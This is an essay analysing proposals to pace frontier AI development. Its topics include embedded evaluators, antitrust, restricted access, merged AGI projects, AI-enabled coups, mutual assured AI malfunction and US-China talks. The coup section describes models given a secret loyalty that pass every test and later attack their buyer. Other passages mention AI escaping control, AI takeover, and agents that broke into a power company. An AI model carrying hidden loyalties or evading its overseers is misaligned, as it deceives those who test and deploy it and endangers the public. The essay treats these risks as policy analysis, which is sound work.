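*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and would benefit from all of its own proposals. Karpf expects the company to revise them if they get in its way. His main example is embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf argues that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them, and that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

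Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf's objection. It proposes that the law require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, along with risk assessments and tests by government agencies or licensed third parties. The government could block a release or internal training run that posed an unacceptable risk. States could usually pass stricter laws. Congress has not passed any of this, so for now the objection applies in full to the evaluators working in Anthropic.

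In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) doubts that legislation would help. Gold argues that only the leading companies understand the technology well enough to draft the rules, and only they can afford the lawyers to comply with them, so each new rule makes it harder for others to catch up. Gold instead proposes a law requiring any company that offers a model to the public to release the model's weights.

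In the pay-off model, this would reduce *g*, because a company could not charge much for a model that its rivals were free to run. It would also make capability much more widely available. But nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, even if the model is good at hacking. Gold believes companies could not avoid the law, but the law exempts internal models. A company could therefore keep its best model for research, or sell it only to selected customers and argue that it was not offering the model to the public.

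### Antitrust law

Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

The subscribers who sued have a reasonable worry. Competition has very quickly improved the service they pay for, and a slowdown would give them less for their money. Companies that meet to agree on when a model is safe to release could also agree to time releases for profit, or agree on what to charge.

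Antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors differently from similar decisions that each makes alone. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something laboratories could adopt individually. This looks legally safer but would make the slowdown weaker, because each company could drop its limit whenever it liked. The White House Accord gives the companies a reason to meet, but it is not a statute and cannot exempt them from antitrust law. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement.

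### Who may consult the strongest models

A company can also hold back by releasing less. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and it had already limited Mythos to approved organisations. Parekh recounts that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

The leading companies are more likely to keep restricting releases than to keep training slowly, which lets followers catch up. Restricting releases reduces their sales, but it helps them stay ahead because it delays distillation and they can still use the model for research.

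How much customers lose depends on whether they are on the approved list. An approved teaching hospital might use the strongest model in existence for a patient with an unexplained fever, while a small hospital in the next town used whatever was on general sale. There are good reasons to restrict access to a model that can break into computer networks, but they do not apply to its knowledge of rare diseases. Unless the filters can block the hacking ability without blocking the medical knowledge, a few companies decide which patients benefit from that knowledge.

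The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would forbid companies to use a model for their own AI research until it was public. This would stop them from building a lead by using models that nobody else had. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, fears that it would create perverse incentives, presumably because a company eager to start its research would want to release the model before its safeguards were ready.

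## A single project, or rival states that deter each other

The promises companies made in autumn 2026 do not bind governments, and a government that feared a rival's AI would want stronger protection. Governments could merge the leading AI projects into one, owned by a single country or by several. Or they could keep separate projects and threaten to sabotage any rival that seemed about to pull far ahead.

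### The case for merging

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the Western companies trying to build AGI became one project. Most of the racing between them would stop. But regulation could also reduce the racing, and competition has some benefits, because companies scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

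A merger might also give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading US developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. At its rate of growth, OpenAI would need 11 months to reach that combined total. The gain from merging comes only once, and bureaucracy could use up some of it. China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to slow down afterwards.

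The effect on security is just as unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection, but it would also attract more determined attacks. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep out less capable thieves than to keep out China.

The number of projects also matters if one badly built system could cause a catastrophe. If each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is about 23 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's calculation favoured many systems because the good ones might hold the bad ones in check. Which calculation is right depends on whether good systems can contain a bad one in time, which nobody knows.

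Some people support a merger because they think it will happen anyway. They expect training to become too expensive for more than one developer, or automated research to give the leader a decisive advantage. Forethought replies that two projects can survive if revenue is more than double the cost of training, and that regulators could force a runaway leader to share its models. These are good reasons to doubt that the market will produce a single project, but a government could still order one.

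Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate so much power.

### How few people a coup would need

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the worst form that this concentration could take. People who seize a country have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and any of these people may refuse or warn somebody. If AI systems do that work, the plotters need far fewer people to cooperate.

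Suppose each person in a plot has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it (an invented figure). The chance that nobody exposes it is less than 2 per cent with 200 people (0.98²⁰⁰) and about 90 per cent with five.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the president. The head of an AI project could give its models a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass every test and later attack the government that bought them. A few insiders could keep the strongest model for themselves and gradually gain power by using it for hacking, weapons design and persuasion.

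To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against such uses, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their best systems with several institutions. They want governments to supervise the projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

A country with only one project could not follow that last recommendation. Auditing would also be harder, since no competitor would have both the skill and the motive to find a hidden loyalty. The project also would not have to sell its best model to keep up with rivals. But having separate companies does not guarantee safety here, since Anthropic and OpenAI already keep their strongest models from the public.

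### Designs that limit the centre

Forethought suggests a project that does only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would tune them and sell access. A hospital could still choose between suppliers, though all their models would have the same base and probably the same blind spots.

The weakness of this design is that only rules would keep the project sharing. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals, but a single project faces no such commercial pressure. Forethought has seen no plan that would reliably stop such a powerful project from ignoring the rules.

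An international project would spread control among governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English and tentatively concludes that such a project is feasible and desirable. It acknowledges that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but argues that a concrete plan makes it easier to judge whether the idea could work.

The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* sketches another version, in which the states with nuclear weapons put all frontier AI development in one complex of data centres. Inspectors check that no member is building a rival system in secret or copying the weights. Eventually the project builds a superintelligence designed to satisfy all the member governments.

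The essay calls this outcome multipolar because no nation dominates the others. But a small group acting together would hold the only frontier systems, so capability would still be centralised. Countries without nuclear weapons and citizens whose governments ignore them would have no say.

The complex would also have to be located in some country. If that country's army seized it, the host would have the chips, the weights and much of the staff. The other members could prevent this only if they were able to disable the complex, so even a joint project might depend on a threat of sabotage.

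### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would make that threat the basis of the whole arrangement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

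They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. A threatened state would therefore try to stop the project, probably in stages. It would first spy on the project, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack the data centre's computers or power supply. As a last resort, it could use missiles. Each step would warn the rival that more severe attacks would follow.

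The threatened state has to know where the large data centres are and roughly what they are doing. Above all, it has to notice when a rival starts what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people. A state that expects to lose its project if it starts a recursion has little reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat would hold both sides back and eventually push them towards inspections and formal limits.

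To keep the threat working, states would have to leave their projects open to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972 when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that neither side could hope to strike first and survive the reply. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states leave their data centres unhardened and build them far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

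This advice is hard to reconcile with preventing theft. A data centre's security would have to be strong enough to stop criminals but weak enough to let in a rival's spies. Inspections could replace the spies, but only if the rivals agreed to them first.

MAIM also conflicts with a merger of the US companies. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage projects like a single national one, which would be easy to see, obviously important and likely to frighten China. The *Washington Examiner*'s *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* describes a related argument by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who used game theory to conclude that a race to superintelligence would threaten international stability even more than the nuclear race did.

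### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work and find that AI does not clearly meet any of them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to this and other criticisms in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
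|---|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A missile launch | Progress is gradual, so no single step is unmistakable | Fully automated research is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
| A visible threat | Defenders can see missiles coming | Developers could hide or scatter their computing | Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily |
| A known attacker | The source is clear | AI could imitate another country's methods | The risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can trace it |
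| Surviving forces | Some weapons would survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI attack | The threatened state acts first, so it need not survive an attack |
| A strike that works | Almost certain | The victim could rebuild or train elsewhere | Data centres, chip supplies and company security are all vulnerable |
| Safe weapons | They do nothing until somebody launches them | AI might escape control | That danger gives even allies a reason to object to a reckless project |
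| Shared understanding | Both sides know the rules | Few governments think this way yet | Security analysts already see the stakes, and norms will adapt |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that some of these conditions do not apply. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it can do harm. They compare MAIM to US efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But this difference also makes MAIM less reassuring. Nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody uses the weapons, whereas MAIM might need several acts of sabotage before anybody took it seriously, and each could start a war.

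A more serious difficulty is that it would be hard to detect when a rival had crossed the red line. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, and fully automated research would be a further step in the same direction. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could give only a very wide range for how much development there had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside whether human researchers were still needed.

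A rival state might not have long to decide. David Abecassis, whose objections Hendrycks and Khoja discuss, thinks a recursion could reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if the recursion were faster. If a state needed two months to notice a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to disable the project, the threat would work only if the recursion took longer than four months.

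### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that sabotage may not be much of a punishment. A state threatened with sabotage loses its project whether it obeys or defies the threat, so it may as well try to complete the project.

Suppose winning is worth *V* to the state that races, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage succeeds with probability *p*. If the state gets nothing by stopping, it will race whenever

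(1 − *p*)*V* > *C*.

With *V* = 100, *C* = 5 and *p* = 0.9, the left side is 10, so the state races even though it expects to fail nine times out of ten. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the state would also have to pay to protect its project, and that its defiance would justify harsher measures. If sabotage came with sanctions that cost the state another 6 units, racing would no longer be worthwhile. But protection also makes sabotage less likely to work. If protection raised *C* to 10 and lowered *p* to 0.8, the state would race unless the sanctions cost it at least 12.5 units.

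The state making the threat has its own calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the rival's project would lead to domination, *D* the cost of being dominated, *w* the chance that sabotage starts a war, and *W* the cost of that war. Sabotage is worthwhile only if

*pqD* > *wW*.

Suppose that domination and war are equally bad and that sabotage works half the time. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of achieving domination, a state should use sabotage only if the risk of war is below 10 per cent. Once the rival's chance reaches 90 per cent, the state should accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. The threat of sabotage is therefore least believable early on, when there is still plenty of time for it.

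Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China would take that risk. The 2018 US nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be a more serious attack. They also think governments may be unwilling to risk a war over superintelligence because they are unsure whether it is a decisive weapon.

Hendrycks and Khoja's strongest reply is that most of these dangers come from the race and would exist without MAIM. States that fear each other's AI will consider sabotage whether or not anybody writes a strategy for it, and agreed warnings are better than guesses. But this reply supports clearer communication more than it supports the claim that MAIM would be stable.

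Rehman's two co-authors have each worked on proposals for RAND, a US research institute, that would make a rival's lead less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In the calculations above, better defences lower both *V* and *D*, so states have less to gain from racing and less reason to sabotage a rival. Such defences do little about an AI that escapes its developer's control.

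### What governments have agreed

On 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for the United States and China to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and planned the next exchange for November. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Amodei welcomed the incident channel.

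The channel could prevent a misunderstanding if, in a repeat of the Hugging Face incident, a US company's agents broke into a Chinese power company. Washington could explain that it had not ordered the attack, though China would have to believe it. The announced agreement does not limit what either country may build or let either inspect the other's data centres. The two leaders also disagree about the danger. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under human control.

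British Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use his country's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

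The G20 includes both the United States and China, whereas the six companies in the White House Accord are all American. But the G20 cannot enforce an agreement, and "human control" could mean almost anything until someone defines a test for it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Independent checks could therefore show more easily that a system is dangerous than that it is safe.

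Both a joint project and mutual deterrence depend on states knowing what the others are doing, so reporting and checks would be useful under either. So far, governments have agreed to talk about incidents, which falls far short of either arrangement.

### Putting numbers on the outcomes

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* compares three possible outcomes. In the unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In the multipolar outcome, no nation has such an advantage before the end of the century. The third is an existential catastrophe, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

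| Outcome | Leading project attempts it | Attempt avoids catastrophe | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6, or 17% |
| Multipolar | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4, or 25% |
| Catastrophe | | | 7/12, or 58% |

The essay argues that bids for dominance would go wrong more often than cooperation because a secret race leaves little time for safety work and rivals who discover it may attack. The reasons are sensible, but the numbers are the writer's guesses, and the result depends mostly on the gap between one-quarter and three-quarters. If the leading project were twice as likely to cooperate as to seek dominance, instead of half as likely, the same figures would give a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe.

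The table also doesn't account for changes of course. In one of the essay's stories, a nation secretly seeks dominance, and other nations find out and force it into a joint project. Suppose a third of the unipolar attempts that the table counts as catastrophes ended this way instead, and the joint projects then did as well as other cooperative ones. The multipolar share would rise to 37.5 per cent and catastrophe would fall to about 46 per cent. Early detection could therefore matter as much as the leader's original intent.

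A larger assumption is that the present situation cannot last. The essay argues that if different groups gain a decisive advantage one after another, one of them will probably make its power permanent. This is plausible if such an advantage exists. But if the leaders' capabilities stay close together, or defences improve as quickly as attacks, perhaps no country will ever gain one. A commenter objects that AI might become an existential danger before it gives any country a recognised military advantage. The writer replies that an AI takeover during the race is the most likely outcome in the forecast anyway.

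The essay also treats each nation as one party. But the United States has several leading companies, and a US victory over China would mean something different if one company held all the power than if five shared it.

### What cheap copying would do

Copying is a bigger problem for a single project than for rival ones, because the project's power depends on nobody else having its models. If a merged project sold its models, followers could train their own on the answers. A thief could also take the weights, even if the project sold nothing. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal a US model if it wanted to.

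As part of its plan for keeping a leader in check, Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. In the *Meek Models* example, the leader's effective compute grew about 14-fold a year, so a tenfold difference equals a lead of ten to eleven months. Open-weight models are already within four to seven months of the leader, so the rule would matter only if a leader began to pull away.

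*DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that the United States should collaborate with China because DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1. This argument is strong if a rival can catch up before a lead becomes useful, but weaker if a lead of a few months is enough to win, because the leader would then not care what followers could do afterwards.

Limited copying could even help deterrence. A reply in the comments on Wildeford and Delaney's essay points out that stealing a rival's weights narrows the gap, as sabotage does, but without destroying anything. A state that could reliably steal each new model would have less reason to attack a data centre. But if the weights spread to dozens of states and companies, each state would have too many parties to watch and deter.

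As training methods improve, training runs become harder to detect. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,800 in two years and fewer than 500 in three. Spies and inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips but might miss one with 500. Within a few years, a joint project or a rival state would therefore find it difficult to enforce a ban on reaching a fixed level of capability.

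A limit on who may develop models beyond the current frontier would last longer, because the most advanced research still takes huge numbers of chips, which a country can't get by copying weights. A country with a stolen model and a small data centre could run it for its own hospitals or hackers, but could not build the next model as quickly as the country it stole from.
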